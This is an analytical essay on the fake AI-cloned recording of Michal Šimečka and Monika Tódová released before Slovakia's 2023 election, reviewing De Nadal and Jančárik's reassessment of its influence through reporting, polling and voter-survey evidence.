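# Did a deepfake swing Slovakia's 2023 election? De Nadal and Jančárik's reassessment

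## The fake recording and the election of 30 September 2023

Slovakia held an early parliamentary election on 30 September 2023. Two days before the vote, a fake recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal, pro-European party Progressive Slovakia (PS), seemed to discuss rigging the election with the journalist Monika Tódová. The recording ("the clip") was a deepfake, meaning audio, video or images made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. PS came second to Smer, the left-populist party of former prime minister Robert Fico, and commentators abroad asked whether this was the first election that a deepfake had swung. In *Beyond the deepfake hype*, a commentary for the HKS Misinformation Review, De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) argued that attributing the result to the clip overlooked most of what had brought Fico back to power.

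### Parties and rules

The government that took office after the 2020 election collapsed in December 2022 after long infighting. In January 2023 its members agreed with a smaller liberal party to amend the constitution so that parliament could call an early election (Deloy, 2023, *Robert Fico's Direction-Social Democracy (Smer-SD) leads the general elections in Slovakia*). Prime Minister Eduard Heger stayed on until May, when two ministers resigned. President Zuzana Čaputová then appointed a caretaker cabinet under the central banker Ľudovít Ódor, which was still in office when the clip appeared.

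Fico had led the country from 2006 to 2010 and again from 2012 to 2018. He resigned after tens of thousands of Slovaks protested over the murder of Ján Kuciak, a journalist who was investigating the Italian mafia's dealings with people close to the government. Smer lost the 2020 election, and a group led by Peter Pellegrini then left to found a rival party, Hlas. By 2023 Fico was attacking the sanctions on Russia and promising to end military aid to Ukraine. Šimečka, a vice-president of the European Parliament, wanted to keep both. His party had no seats in the national parliament because it had run in 2020 in an alliance that won 6.96% of the vote, just below the 7% that such an alliance needed.

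A party standing alone needs 5% of the vote to enter parliament. Parties that clear the threshold share 150 seats in proportion to their votes. No party in 2023 was likely to come near the 76 seats needed for a majority, so coming first would not guarantee being able to govern. An event in the last days of the campaign could in principle affect either who came first or who could govern.

### The clip and the fakes before it

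Slovak voters had already encountered cloned voices by the end of September. About a week before the vote, Kulturblog, an outlet with ties to the far-right party Republika, released a recording of a fake Čaputová endorsing one of the party's candidates, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 573*. Republika followed with two campaign videos that imitated Čaputová and Šimečka. In one, a man who introduces himself as Michal says he used to believe in seventy genders and now votes for Republika. Żarna (2024), in *Wybrane przykłady dezinformacji podczas kampanii wyborczej do Rady Narodowej Republiki Słowackiej*, a Polish study of disinformation in the campaign, notes that the disclaimer came fifteen seconds into a twenty-second film. The videos drew almost 50,000 views on Facebook. Its owner, Meta, found no breach of its rules and accepted payment to promote them.

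A more deceptive fake followed on 25 or 26 September (accounts differ). In it, an imitation of Šimečka's voice announced that a PS government would raise the price of beer by 70 to 100 per cent. The party had no such plan. Rudolf Huliak, a candidate on the list of the nationalist party SNS, was among those who posted the fake.

The clip lasted two minutes and thirteen seconds and showed a blurry still photograph of each supposed speaker, with subtitles. The International Press Institute (IPI), which reconstructed the case with the German newspaper taz, published a translated transcript. The fake Tódová first asks about ballots and polling stations in Bratislava and the Prešov region. The fake Šimečka talks about votes from Roma settlements, where one local leader has told him that his people already have practice. When the conversation turns to her own reward, she asks whether she will win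 a raffle by chance. He answers that the sum, and a way of paying it that nobody can pin on her as a bribe, will depend on seats in parliament. He adds that the worst she could face is probation.

Tódová had reported for years in the daily Denník N on corruption around Fico, who had often attacked her by name. Election fraud was also a familiar theme. A survey by the Central European Digital Media Observatory found that up to 54% of voters feared it, and both Smer and Republika had campaigned on the danger of a manipulated vote.

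The forgery was uneven. Tódová told taz that the voice sounded like hers, but she recalled in *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023), by the Czech journalist Ondřej Kundra in The Dial, that she had thought nobody could believe anything so silly. Sentences broke off and the pauses between speakers were too long. In a fact-check quoted in ANSA's *Disinformation alarm in Slovakia fuelled by IA* (2023), the news agency AFP found "several anomalies" and unnatural voices, but acknowledged that no tool could identify AI-made content with certainty. Still, friends wrote to Tódová that colleagues with university degrees had believed the recording.

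### Thursday, 28 September

The fullest account of how the clip spread is *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023), from the newsroom Investigative Center of Ján Kuciak (ICJK). Kőváry Sólymos used the data that the messaging service Telegram keeps with each file to date the video file's creation to shortly after 10:00 that morning; IPI gives the time as 10:04. The soundtrack may be older than the video.

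At 12:05 Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister and Supreme Court president who openly supported Russia's invasion of Ukraine, forwarded the file from a private account named "Gabika Ha" to his public Telegram channel. At about 15:00 Peter Marček, a former member of parliament who had visited occupied Crimea in 2018, posted it on his two personal Facebook accounts, where it reached its largest audience. According to IPI's timeline, a Facebook user sent Tódová the link at around 15:20. At 15:58 Denník N posted a short statement that the video was a hoax.

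The police issued a general warning about AI-made videos and recordings that afternoon. Kőváry Sólymos puts the warning about an hour after Marček's post, while IPI puts it at 16:41. AFP, which checks Slovak Facebook posts for Meta, began work at 15:45 after a tip from outside experts. It published its finding shortly before 22:00, seven hours after Marček's post and almost ten after Harabin's.

Platforms reacted unevenly. The Interior Ministry's Center for Combating Hybrid Threats, which deals with disinformation and similar operations, examined the clip and worked with the media regulator, which alerted the companies. TikTok acted first and Meta by late evening, according to The Dial. The regulator sent 48 notices. Żarna reports that Meta removed 13 of the videos, put a warning label on about as many, and left 22 online. Meta's policy on manipulated media covered faked video but not faked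 audio, as Women Press Freedom's *Slovakia* (2023) points out. Marček's post stayed up with a label, and the clip circulated freely on Telegram.

### What the election silence changed

All of this happened during the election silence, the 48 hours before a Slovak election when the law forbids campaigning and polling and keeps the media from discussing the contest. *Wired* judged that these rules made the post "difficult to widely debunk", in a passage that the security writer Schneier reproduced in *Deepfake Election Interference in Slovakia*. The rules did restrict officials, who could say only that the recording concerned the chairman of one of the competing parties. The police warning omitted even that detail.

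But the silence was far from complete. Denník N called the clip a hoax the same afternoon, Šimečka dismissed it on X as "colossal, evident" nonsense, and AFP published a detailed refutation that evening. Foreign reporters were free to write about it, and Bloomberg Law's *Trolls in Slovakian Election Tap AI Deepfakes to Spread Disinfo* (2023) described the clip on 29 September. The ban did not stop Harabin and Marček from sharing it, and on the eve of the vote Russian state television broadcast an interview in which Harabin suggested that the election was rigged.

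The silence therefore mainly held back ordinary news coverage, and the effect of that is harder to judge than it looks. Evening bulletins would have carried the denial to people who had heard the clip, but also the accusation to many more who had not.

### How many people it reached

Harabin's Telegram post drew over 13,000 views and almost 500 shares. Marček's posts drew about 50,000 views and fewer than 5,000 reactions, comments and shares combined. Robert Barca, the AFP fact-checker who handled the case, put the Facebook total above 100,000 and added 30,000 from a single Instagram post.

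These are counts of views, although some later accounts reported them as numbers of people. One person can watch a video twice or see it on two platforms. Slovakia had about 3.5 million Facebook users, so even if 100,000 views had each come from a different user, the clip would have reached about 3% of them. The published totals also do not separate views before the polls closed from views afterwards, when the clip had become a news story.

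Nobody could measure the clip's full reach, because it spread mostly through personal profiles, which CrowdTangle, Meta's tool for tracking posts, did not cover. Kőváry Sólymos searched CrowdTangle for the last week of September and found only 20 posts about the clip on public pages, public groups and verified profiles, several of them debunking it. People also shared the video in closed groups and comment threads, and forwarded a written transcript by chain email, where readers could not hear how clumsy the voice imitation was. Daniel Milo, who headed the Interior Ministry's centre, called what his staff had found "just the tip of the iceberg". He may have been right, but no figure supports his claim, and the measured reach is best treated as a minimum.

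### Who made it

Nobody has shown who made the clip, which has been traced only as far as the account "Gabika Ha". Harabin had forwarded material from that account 27 times before. This included photographs from a festival earlier in September, and whoever took them must have spent the day with him, so the sender was almost certainly not a stranger. Harabin told ICJK that he did not remember sharing the clip. His spokesman later told taz that sharing it had been a "private decision".

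Suspicion of Russia rests largely on timing. On the day Harabin posted the clip, Sergei Naryshkin, head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, accused the United States of using blackmail and bribery to secure a PS victory. The Dial reports that Naryshkin referred to the clip two hours after Harabin posted it, but the timestamps contradict this. Kőváry Sólymos writes that the Russian state agency RIA Novosti was the first to report the statement, at 11:43 "local time". IPI treats 11:43 as Moscow time and converts it to 10:43 in one place and 9:43 in another. The correct conversion is 10:43, because Moscow was one hour ahead of Bratislava in September. All of these times are before Harabin's post at 12:05, and the passages that ICJK and IPI quote from the statement don't mention a recording.

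The corrected order makes it unlikely that a forger simply read the news and produced something to match, because if RIA's report appeared at 10:43 or 11:43, the video file already existed by then. Coordination would explain the overlap, but so would coincidence, since pro-Russian politicians and websites had long been alleging fraud. Milo was working on the hypothesis of Russian involvement and told The Dial that he would have done it this way "if I were a Russian operative", but he also told Denník N that his centre could not prove a connection. IPI's case study goes further and presents the affair as a demonstration of Russian information warfare, but its evidence supports only the narrower claim that the clip's most prominent distributors were pro-Kremlin Slovak politicians.

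Tódová filed a criminal complaint for defamation and damage to the rights of others, according to IPI's *Slovakia*. In January 2024 the prosecutor's office declined to investigate because, she said, it saw no criminal offence. It is unclear how the case was revived, but on 6 March 2024 she testified in what Women Press Freedom described as an active investigation. That appears to be the last reported step, and no charge or verdict was known by late 2026.

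### The result and the coalition

Turnout on 30 September was 68.4%. Smer won by almost exactly five percentage points, and Republika, at 4.75%, narrowly missed the threshold.

| Party | Share of vote | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| Smer | 22.94% | 42 |
| Progressive Slovakia (PS) | 17.96% | 32 |
| Hlas | 14.70% | 27 |
| OĽaNO and allies (anti-corruption, in the previous government) | 8.89% | 16 |
| Christian Democratic Movement (KDH) | 6.82% | 12 |
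| Freedom and Solidarity (SaS, liberal) | 6.32% | 11 |
| SNS (nationalist) | 5.62% | 10 |

President Čaputová gave Fico, as leader of the largest party, the first chance to form a government. About two weeks after the vote, he agreed a coalition of Smer, Hlas and SNS, which together held 79 of the 150 seats. Without Hlas, he would have lacked a majority even if the Christian Democrats had joined. Šimečka also needed Hlas. PS, OĽaNO, the Christian Democrats and SaS had 71 seats, five short of a majority, while a coalition of PS, Hlas, the Christian Democrats and SaS would have had 82.

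## How the clip was blamed for the result, and De Nadal and Jančárik's answer, October 2023 to August 2024

The claim that the clip had decided the election emerged within a week of the vote, largely in headlines. On 3 October 2023, Morgan Meaker argued in Wired that Slovakia's deepfakes showed that AI was a danger to democracy, and called the election a "test case". The next day, a Bloomberg newsletter presented the Slovak fakes as a preview of elections to come. On 7 October, The Times published Peter Conradi's *Was Slovakia election the first swung by deepfakes?* (2023).

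The article itself was more cautious than its headline. Conradi wrote that it was "still not clear how much" the fakes had influenced the result. Tomáš Valášek, a vice-president of PS, told him that the fakes had not worked, because the party's own analysis suggested that PS had been better at winning over undecided voters in the last days. Valášek's doubt is more credible because a losing party has an obvious motive to blame a forgery, but an analysis that flatters his own campaign is hardly neutral evidence. Veronika Hinčová Frankovská of the fact-checking organisation Demagog SK suggested that even if the fakes changed no minds, they might have motivated opponents of PS to vote.

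The Dial went furthest, stating as fact in the subheading of its November article that an altered video "swung a recent national election". In the article itself, Ondřej Kundra concedes that nobody can definitively gauge the fake's influence on the outcome.

The clip was easy to blame for the result because, as the story went, Šimečka led, the clip appeared, and he lost. Reporters disagreed about whether he had led. In *How AI is supercharging political disinformation ops*, a newsletter from the week after the vote, Biddle described the two parties as having polled neck and neck. Others based his lead on the exit polls.

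By the winter, commentators were using the case to predict what could happen in other countries. Levine and Savoia, in *Slovakia's election deep fakes show how AI could be a danger*, presented it as a warning for American elections that November. In January 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton wrote in Platformer's *OpenAI makes an election plan* that what had happened in Slovakia would "likely soon occur in many more countries". De Nadal and Jančárik quote this as Newton's own prediction, but omit the sentence's closing words, "experts say". Newton was summarising a Financial Times survey of specialists. He added that it was difficult to determine how much the clip had influenced the vote, and he ended the column on a hopeful note.

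One of those specialists was Henry Ajder, a consultant on generative AI, who told the Financial Times that worries about elections had been "overblown until this year". Fortune (2024) reported that by March 2024 Ajder thought the question was no longer whether deepfakes could affect elections but how influential they would be.

### A commentary without new data

Lluis de Nadal, a sociologist at the University of Glasgow, and Peter Jančárik, who works for the Czech internet company Seznam.cz, published *Beyond the deepfake hype* in the HKS Misinformation Review on 22 August 2024. The article, which the journal labels a commentary, draws on press reports, opinion surveys and earlier scholarship. It does not measure how many voters heard the clip or how many changed their vote because of it. Such evidence can show that the popular story leaves out a great deal, but not that the clip had no effect,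 which De Nadal and Jančárik do not claim. They conclude that the idea of a first election swung by deepfakes "appears reductive".

De Nadal and Jančárik are just as wary of assuming that disinformation has little effect. They think some critics of the earlier panic over "fake news" relied too heavily on the limited-effects paradigm, the view held by many media scholars that campaign messages mostly reinforce what people already think and seldom change votes. They agree with the media scholar Lucas Graves that the paradigm defines effects so narrowly that the results are bound to look marginal. For instance, a false story about vote-rigging might change nobody's choice of party but still make people less willing to accept the result.

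De Nadal and Jančárik's position is awkward but defensible. They declined to use the limited-effects paradigm, which would have given them a quick reason to dismiss the clip, so they have to argue from the circumstances of the Slovak case.

### Did recordings ever speak for themselves?

In January 2024 the Financial Times columnist Tim Harford used the Slovak case to ask how long people would go on trusting video evidence. De Nadal and Jančárik reply that the question assumes a past in which recordings simply showed the truth. They draw on Britt Paris and Joan Donovan's 2019 account of a "politics of evidence", in which a recording becomes proof only when someone with standing presents it, interprets it and persuades others to accept it, a process that usually favours powerful people. De Nadal and Jančárik's example is the bystander's film of the police officer Derek Chauvin killing George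 Floyd in 2020. The official account described a medical incident, but the film spread worldwide and later became crucial evidence at Chauvin's murder trial.

The clip fits this description well. Tódová told The Times that her friends and readers realised it was a deepfake, while people who had voted for Smer or Republika thought it was real. Both groups could hear the same clumsy audio, but they believed different people about it.

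The argument doesn't fully answer Harford, though. The Floyd film could overturn an official account partly because viewers assumed that a passer-by with a phone could not have faked it. If convincing forgery becomes easy, a police department facing such a film can claim that it was forged. Recordings have always needed interpreters, but the interpreters' work could become harder. De Nadal and Jančárik allow for this when they write that new technology creates "new opportunities for negotiating expertise", but they don't discuss what it would mean for the next bystander who films the police.

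### The lead that was only apparent

The Slovak Spectator reported that an exit poll by the agency Focus had PS ahead of Smer by 23.5% to 21.9%. De Nadal and Jančárik argue that this lead was an illusion, because distrustful Fico supporters were unwilling to cooperate with pollsters. They cite a newspaper interview in which the director of Focus admitted a mistake.

Valášek had already given this explanation to The Times in October 2023, saying that many Smer voters believed the pollsters were part of a plot to rig the election. Dohnal (2023), in *Polls by Focus, Ako, NMS and Ipsos were relatively accurare*, summarised a similar analysis by the daily Sme, which attributed every agency's underestimate of Smer to some of the party's anti-system voters, who "apparently refuse to communicate" with pollsters. The word "apparently" is warranted because people who refuse to talk to pollsters do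 not give their reasons.

De Nadal and Jančárik could have made a simpler objection. Pollsters conduct exit polls among people who have already voted, so a party that leads in the exit poll and trails in the count did not lose voters in between. The gap measures the pollsters' error. This objection removes the most striking evidence for the clip's influence, but it does not show what effect the clip had in the two days before those people voted.

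### The ground the clip fell on

Most of De Nadal and Jančárik's case against the claim that the clip swung the election concerns Slovakia itself. They describe websites and social media profiles that had pushed pro-Kremlin narratives since at least 2010. These outlets defended the annexation of Crimea and denied that pro-Russian separatists had any part in downing the passenger plane MH17. They also cast doubt on the Slovak elections of 2019 and 2020, so the clip's theme of a stolen vote was already years old. The outlets later spread Covid-19 conspiracy theories and justified the invasion of Ukraine.

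The article then describes the audience. Slovaks were among the most conspiracy-minded people in Europe, and most of those who sided with Russia in the war believed that powerful groups control the world. Only 18% trusted their government. People who trusted mainstream media were 40 percentage points more likely to blame Russia for the war than those who didn't. Since the nineteenth century, many Slovaks had seen Russia as a fellow Slavic nation and a liberator from Austro-Hungarian rule, and almost four in five still called it a traditional Slavic brother. Sympathy for Russia fell after the invasion but recovered as the war raised energy worries and brought in refugees. Of Slovaks, 69% thought the state gave the refugees preferential treatment.

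Other sources support the general picture. Shortly before the election, EU DisinfoLab (2023), a Brussels-based organisation that studies disinformation, wrote that Slovak society was the most prone to conspiracy theories in Central and Eastern Europe and that only 27% of Slovaks trusted the media.

The sourcing of individual figures is weaker. De Nadal and Jančárik credit the 18%, the 40-point gap and the 69% to *Voices of Central and Eastern Europe* (2020), a report by the Bratislava think tank GLOBSEC, but date it to 2023. The report came out in June 2020, and its data came from polls conducted that March, according to GLOBSEC's *More Than 50% of Respondents Would Choose Liberal Democracy*. Those polls could not have measured opinions about the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The 18% is genuine, but it comes from a later survey, announced in GLOBSEC's *Central and Eastern Europe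 second year into the war* (2023). The other two figures probably come from that survey too. The figure about the Slavic brother does date from 2020, so it describes opinion before the full-scale invasion.

The same GLOBSEC announcement qualifies De Nadal and Jančárik's argument in two places. They write of "strong anti-NATO sentiments", but although support for membership had dropped from 72% to 58% in a year, 58% is still a majority. They also attribute low trust in institutions largely to domestic and foreign operations against democracy, together with chaotic government. Katarína Klingová, the GLOBSEC researcher quoted in the announcement, instead emphasised the turmoil of the 2020–2023 coalition, which she blamed for the loss of trust and said had created "fertile grounds" for opposition parties to exploit.

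De Nadal and Jančárik's article presents distrust and affinity with Russia as "overlooked factors", but Conradi had already discussed much of this in The Times. He wrote about Slavic nationalism, liberation from Austria-Hungary and "Ukraine fatigue", and explained why Smer voters avoided pollsters, although the headline suggested a different cause for the result. De Nadal and Jančárik add detail and survey data to his account.

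These conditions help explain how a politician with Fico's message could win 23% of the vote, but they do not rule out that the clip also had an effect. A forgery about vote-buying should work best on people who already expect fraud, and De Nadal and Jančárik write that it is hard to imagine "more fertile ground for the deepfake".

The clip's effect then depends on whether the receptive voters were still open to persuasion. If most of them had settled on Smer or a similar party long before, the clip matched what they already believed and could at most have brought more of them to the polls. If many belonged to the 30% of voters who, by The Dial's account, were undecided a week before the clip appeared, their distrust made it more dangerous. The article contains no evidence on this point, because attitudes formed over years cannot show what happened in the two days between the clip's release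 and the vote.

It also treats the election as a two-way contest between Fico and Šimečka. Conradi had pointed out that Fico might come first and still fail to form a coalition. De Nadal and Jančárik explain why Fico won but do not address whether the clip could have affected who could govern.

### The cost of alarm

De Nadal and Jančárik want politicians and technology companies to do more against misinformation, but they also argue against alarm. They fear that people who see the new media only as a threat to democracy will accept laws that restrict debate. They cite a 2024 review by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, which found that recent laws had weakened protections for independent journalism in countries including Germany and Hungary. Several governments have made "fake news" a crime and punish it with fines, suspension of publications or imprisonment.

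That is a good reason to draft laws carefully, but it has no bearing on whether the clip changed votes. The article does not name any law that the Slovak affair inspired, and some of the legislation then under way was much narrower than the laws it warns about. Platformer reported that Washington, Minnesota and Michigan had passed laws during 2023 requiring disclosure in campaign advertisements made with AI. Such laws do not restrict political argument, and they would have done little against an anonymous recording on Telegram.

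### What De Nadal and Jančárik refuse to dismiss

But De Nadal and Jančárik also spend about half of their argument explaining why they doubt that a reassuring 2023 article in the same journal holds everywhere. In that article, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown because most people get their news from mainstream sources and see little misinformation, so better fakes would largely go unnoticed.

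One reason is that researchers can estimate how far a falsehood travels on an open platform, but not in encrypted messaging applications. Propagandists increasingly use WhatsApp and Telegram, where moderation is loose and people trust others in their own networks. The article describes Telegram as a haven for pro-Russian propaganda in Slovakia and says that the clip appears to have circulated widely on pro-Fico channels there. The source is Conradi, who got this from Tomáš Kriššák, an analyst at the Slovak company Gerulata Technologies.

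The article's emphasis on encryption does not fit well with what is known about how the clip spread. Most of the counted views were on Facebook, which Kőváry Sólymos calls the "centre of spread" in an investigation that De Nadal and Jančárik cite for another purpose. Research limited to encrypted apps would therefore have missed the clip's largest known audience. Harabin's Telegram channel was public, and the personal Facebook profiles where much of the unmeasured sharing took place are not encrypted either. The counts are only a minimum, however, so they do not prove the article wrong. Kriššák told The Times that "hundreds of thousands" had heard the clip, and private forwarding might explain the gap between that figure and the counts, but he gave no method for his estimate.

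Another reason is that the reassuring studies come from a limited range of countries. Where few people trust the news, more of them look for alternatives, so De Nadal and Jančárik infer that Slovaks probably consume more misinformation than these studies would suggest. They add that even a small group of believers can have a disproportionate influence on politics, citing QAnon, the American conspiracy movement. The inference about Slovaks is plausible but untested. Slovaks who distrust the news may turn to pro-Kremlin websites or stop following the news altogether, and the article has no data on how often they did either.

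The article's most original argument is that counting how much misinformation people meet online may matter little in a country where party leaders spread it themselves. In August 2023 Fico, the leader of Smer, published a video in which he called Ukrainian soldiers "pure fascists". It drew tens of thousands of interactions, and major news outlets picked it up. Marček's posts of the voice-cloned clip drew fewer than 5,000, though interactions are only a rough measure of response.

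Writers on deepfakes had worried mainly about the "liar's dividend", a term from the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron. Once the public knows that recordings can be faked, a politician caught on a genuine recording can call it a fake and benefit from the general doubt. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, described the same problem in an interview that The Times quoted, asking how anyone will determine whether a recording is real when a candidate really is caught saying something. Politicians did something different with the clip.

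De Nadal and Jančárik describe how a politician can attack an opponent by presenting a fake recording of them as genuine, relying on its realism and claiming to believe in it. This is the reverse of the liar's dividend, which protects the person on a genuine recording when the public doubts that it is real.

Marček, for example, wrote in a Facebook post that the article does not quote, "If this recording is real, and I have no doubt of that," then PS was finished and the police would soon be coming, according to The Dial. He could use the "if" as an excuse should the recording prove fake, but he was still telling his followers to trust it. When Kőváry Sólymos asked where he had found the video, he said he received about 300 messages and posted what he liked. He did not reply when she asked whether he considered it credible.

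Holding a politician responsible for sharing a fake recording requires showing that he knew it was fake, and a claim of honest belief is hard to disprove. People passed on forgeries in apparent good faith long before AI. De Nadal and Jančárik call the practice a new challenge, but their own argument about evidence should have led them to acknowledge that it is much older. Their description of the sharers as "prominent politicians" also needs qualifying, because neither Harabin nor Marček still held office. Fico, whose endorsement would have carried far more weight, stayed silent about the clip.

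### What they say about the forecasts

In *Beyond the deepfake hype*, De Nadal and Jančárik welcome calls for vigilance and the legislation then in progress. They write that "action is urgently needed", because technology companies were withdrawing their misinformation policies and disinformation researchers were under political attack. They reject alarmism, by which they mean stories that attribute existential risks to generative AI. Such stories encourage quick fixes that could centralise control over what counts as true, and let politicians pose as saviours. The paper does not predict that AI would do little harm in the elections of 2024, though later readers could easily take it that way.

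De Nadal and Jančárik judge the forecast in only half a sentence, writing that "even if the prospect of electoral chaos seems unlikely", researchers should still find out how private messaging works and how politicians and online misinformation reinforce each other. They give no probability, do not define chaos, and do not look at the elections that had already taken place by August 2024, including those in India, the European Union and Britain.

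De Nadal and Jančárik worry most that the conditions behind Fico's victory will spread as trust in the media declines and sympathy for Putin grows in Europe and in the American Republican party. Another Slovak deepfake troubles them less. People would then be divided less over facts than over values, which fact-checkers can't correct. This is also a forecast, and a sweeping one. They support the claim that pro-Putin politics is growing with two press articles, one about "Putin's faction" in Europe and the other about a Republican "Putin cult". That is thin support in a commentary that warns against alarmist stories.

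## What polls and voter studies say about the clip's effect

A researcher would measure the clip's effect by asking the same voters about their plans before it appeared and about what they did afterwards, but no such survey is known. The available evidence is less direct: polls that ended just before 28 September, exit polls, research on voters' motives and the official count. It can't establish the size of the effect, but it does put an upper limit on it.

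### The exit polls

Voters' answers to the exit polls already reflected any effect the clip had on their votes, so the polls' errors need another explanation. Like Focus, the agency Median put PS first, by 20.0% to 19.1%. It questioned 16,805 voters for the public broadcaster RTVS, according to The Slovak Spectator.

The usual explanation for the error, that Smer voters avoid pollsters, fits Median's poll better than Focus's. When one party's supporters refuse to answer, every other party's share rises in proportion. Focus had Smer at 21.9%, only one point too low, and refusals on that scale would have lifted PS from its actual 18.0% to about 18.2%. Focus had PS at 23.5%, so most of its error came from finding too many PS voters.

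Where Focus conducted its interviews may be part of the reason. Gyárfášová, Hlatky and Slosiarik (2024) report in *Mobile Voters*, a study based on the exit poll, that Focus interviewed voters in 170 of about 6,000 electoral districts, chosen because they had matched national results in earlier elections. But 54% of the voters in the exit poll had switched parties since 2020, the highest share on record, so districts that were typical in 2020 may not have been in 2023.

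### The last polls before the clip

Six agencies finished their final polls between 24 and 26 September, which makes these a better baseline.

| Agency | Interviews, September | Smer | PS | Hlas | SNS | Republika |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 25–26 | 19.8% | 19.3% | 11.9% | 4.8% | 8.0% |
| Focus | 22–26 | 18.0% | 16.6% | 13.7% | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| AKO | 20–26 | 17.7% | 18.0% | 15.0% | 6.0% | 5.4% |
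| Ipsos | 22–25 | 20.6% | 19.8% | 11.9% | 5.7% | 7.6% |
| SANEP | 17–25 | 22.6% | 16.1% | 15.3% | 6.0% | 7.4% |
| NMS | 21–24 | 19.4% | 19.7% | 10.5% | 5.4% | 8.5% |
| Average | | 19.7% | 18.3% | 13.1% | 5.7% | 7.4% |
| Result | | 22.9% | 18.0% | 14.7% | 5.6% | 4.8% |

Smer led in four of the six polls, and PS led in the other two by only 0.3 points, so PS had no clear lead when the clip appeared. If the clip had driven large numbers of voters away from PS, the party should have fallen well short of its polls. It finished only 0.3 points below its polling average, while Smer finished 3.3 points above its own, so the main discrepancy to explain is Smer's gain.

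*Volebné preferencie politických strán* (Slosiarik, 2023), which reports Focus's last poll, shows the same contrast in its 95% intervals. PS's election result fell within its interval of 14.0% to 19.3%, but Smer's was well outside its interval of 15.3% to 20.8%. These intervals account only for random sampling error, and the true figure can fall outside them when people refuse to take part.

Polls disagreed on whether PS was rising before the election, which matters to any argument that the clip stopped its rise. Ipsos' *Prieskum volebných preferencií politických strán* (2023) showed PS going from 17.2% to 19.8% in a week, the largest gain of any party. But Focus had it almost unchanged since mid-September, and AKO had it slightly down. Across the six agencies, PS's average was one point higher in the last poll than in the one before, roughly two weeks earlier. At that pace, PS would have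 reached about 18.7% on election day, or some 22,000 more votes than it received. This projection is rough, but even if the clip caused the entire shortfall, that shortfall was far smaller than the margin by which PS lost.

Projecting PS's rise in a straight line may also underestimate the support it could have gained. In *Going in Different Directions?*, a comparison of the Polish and Slovak elections, Haughton, Pomorska and colleagues (2024) write that the rise hinted at a bandwagon like the one that carried OĽaNO to victory in 2020. They attribute the absence of a bandwagon to the limited appeal of PS's social liberalism in much of the country, Šimečka's lack of executive experience, and the continued split of the opposition to Fico between rival parties. Their explanation does not involve the clip.

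It is also possible that the polls had underestimated PS all along and that the party would have done better without the clip. The data can't rule this out, but a poll from early November gives it little support. The clip was widely known to be fake by then, and any misled voters had had a month to return to PS. Ipsos found PS at 19.1%, slightly below its level before the clip, and Smer at 24%. Winners often gain support after an election, so Smer's rise reveals little about what its voters had intended in September.

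### Why the polls missed Smer

The daily Sme blamed the polling error on Smer voters who avoid pollsters. According to Dohnal, Sme judged the pre-election polls relatively accurate and AKO's the most accurate, although AKO had Smer 5.2 points too low, the worst miss of the six. If Sme was right, the absence of these Smer voters inflated every other party's share in the polls. Correcting for this lowers PS's polling average from 18.3% to about 17.5%, which would mean PS did slightly better in the election than the corrected polls implied. That would fit Valášek's claim that PS won over undecided voters at the end.

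Late switching is another explanation. Republika finished 2.7 points below its polling average, and Sme rodina, a conservative party from the previous government, finished about 2.5 points below its own. Together they lost about as much as Smer and Hlas gained. Sme rodina was polling just under the 5% threshold, which gave its supporters a reason to choose a larger party.

Exit polls show similar shifts over a longer period. Of those who voted for the far-right ĽSNS in 2020, 29% chose Smer in 2023. Of Sme rodina's former voters, 21% chose Smer and 22% chose Hlas. Gyárfášová and colleagues attribute much of the shift among far-right voters to Fico's radicalisation on cultural questions and foreign policy. But their figures compare one election with the next, so they can't show whether a voter switched in May or on the last Thursday of the campaign.

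Some of Republika's apparent loss may not have been real. Both exit polls put the party at about 6%, but it won 4.75%, so surveys seem to have overstated its support even among people who had already voted. Its decline had also begun before the clip. A voter who believed PS was stealing the election might well have switched to PS's strongest opponent, but the polls cannot separate that motive from others.

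### Did fear of fraud bring people out to vote?

In *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, Afifi argues that the clip contributed to Fico's success by galvanising disenchanted voters, which it could have done without changing anyone's choice of party. The argument is plausible, because anger about a stolen election is a good reason to vote. But Afifi wrote in early 2024 with little data and calls the analysis speculative and hypothetical, which is in tension with the paper's conclusion that AI-generated misinformation played a "key role".

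Turnout figures offer little support for the idea that the clip brought out extra Smer voters. Lifting the party from its polling average to its result would have required votes from about 120,000 people who would otherwise have stayed at home, raising turnout by 2.7 points. Before the clip appeared, Ipsos had projected 69% turnout, and the actual figure was 68.5%. A surge among Smer supporters could still have coincided with a fall among others, and turnout forecasts are not precise enough to rule out such a surge.

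In the exit poll, people who had voted in earlier elections but not in 2020 favoured Smer over PS by 25% to 12%. They made up 8% of Smer's voters, or about 54,000 votes. Even if the clip had brought out all of these Smer voters, Smer would still have beaten PS by some 93,000 votes without them. This calculation leaves out people who voted in 2020 and had meant to skip 2023 but changed their minds, because an exit poll cannot identify them.

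CEDMO, the Central European Digital Media Observatory, had Ipsos survey more than 2,000 people online in each of several waves. In early September, weeks before the clip appeared, 51% found a report about possible election-rigging credible. In the wave from 22 September to 1 October, 53% did. The increase is within the margin of error, but six of that wave's ten days fell before the clip appeared, so the survey could have missed a sudden rise at the end.

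In the late-September wave, almost two thirds of respondents had come across the claim that a government led by PS could threaten the traditional family and the healthy upbringing of young people, and 56% believed it. The claim had spread much further than the clip is known to have spread. Voters who believed it had a reason to vote against PS whether or not they heard the forged recording.

CEDMO's reports on its September and October survey waves include no results for a question about the clip, so they cannot show how many people heard or believed it. In October, CEDMO found that Smer voters were more likely than the general population to believe false reports and pass them on. The share of people who said they had not encountered disinformation in the previous month barely changed between waves, from 54% to 56%. This is weak evidence about the clip, because anyone it fooled would not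 have counted it as disinformation.

### The reasons voters gave

*Mobile Voters* also has the broadest evidence on why people voted as they did. Focus asked 19,945 voters to choose one reason for their vote from a list of fourteen, which the researchers had compiled from the parties' campaign appeals. The most common answer, chosen by 15%, was that the party was the lesser evil. Fighting corruption and having the best leader were each chosen by 12%. Only 6% of all voters chose protection from higher prices, but 40% of Smer's voters did.

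The list had no option for fear of a rigged election. Someone who had heard the clip and voted against PS would have had to choose another reason, perhaps "lesser evil", so the survey could not have detected even a large effect from the clip. Gyárfášová and colleagues also warn that voters may invent a reason after the fact. The survey does show that Smer voters had other reasons for their choice.

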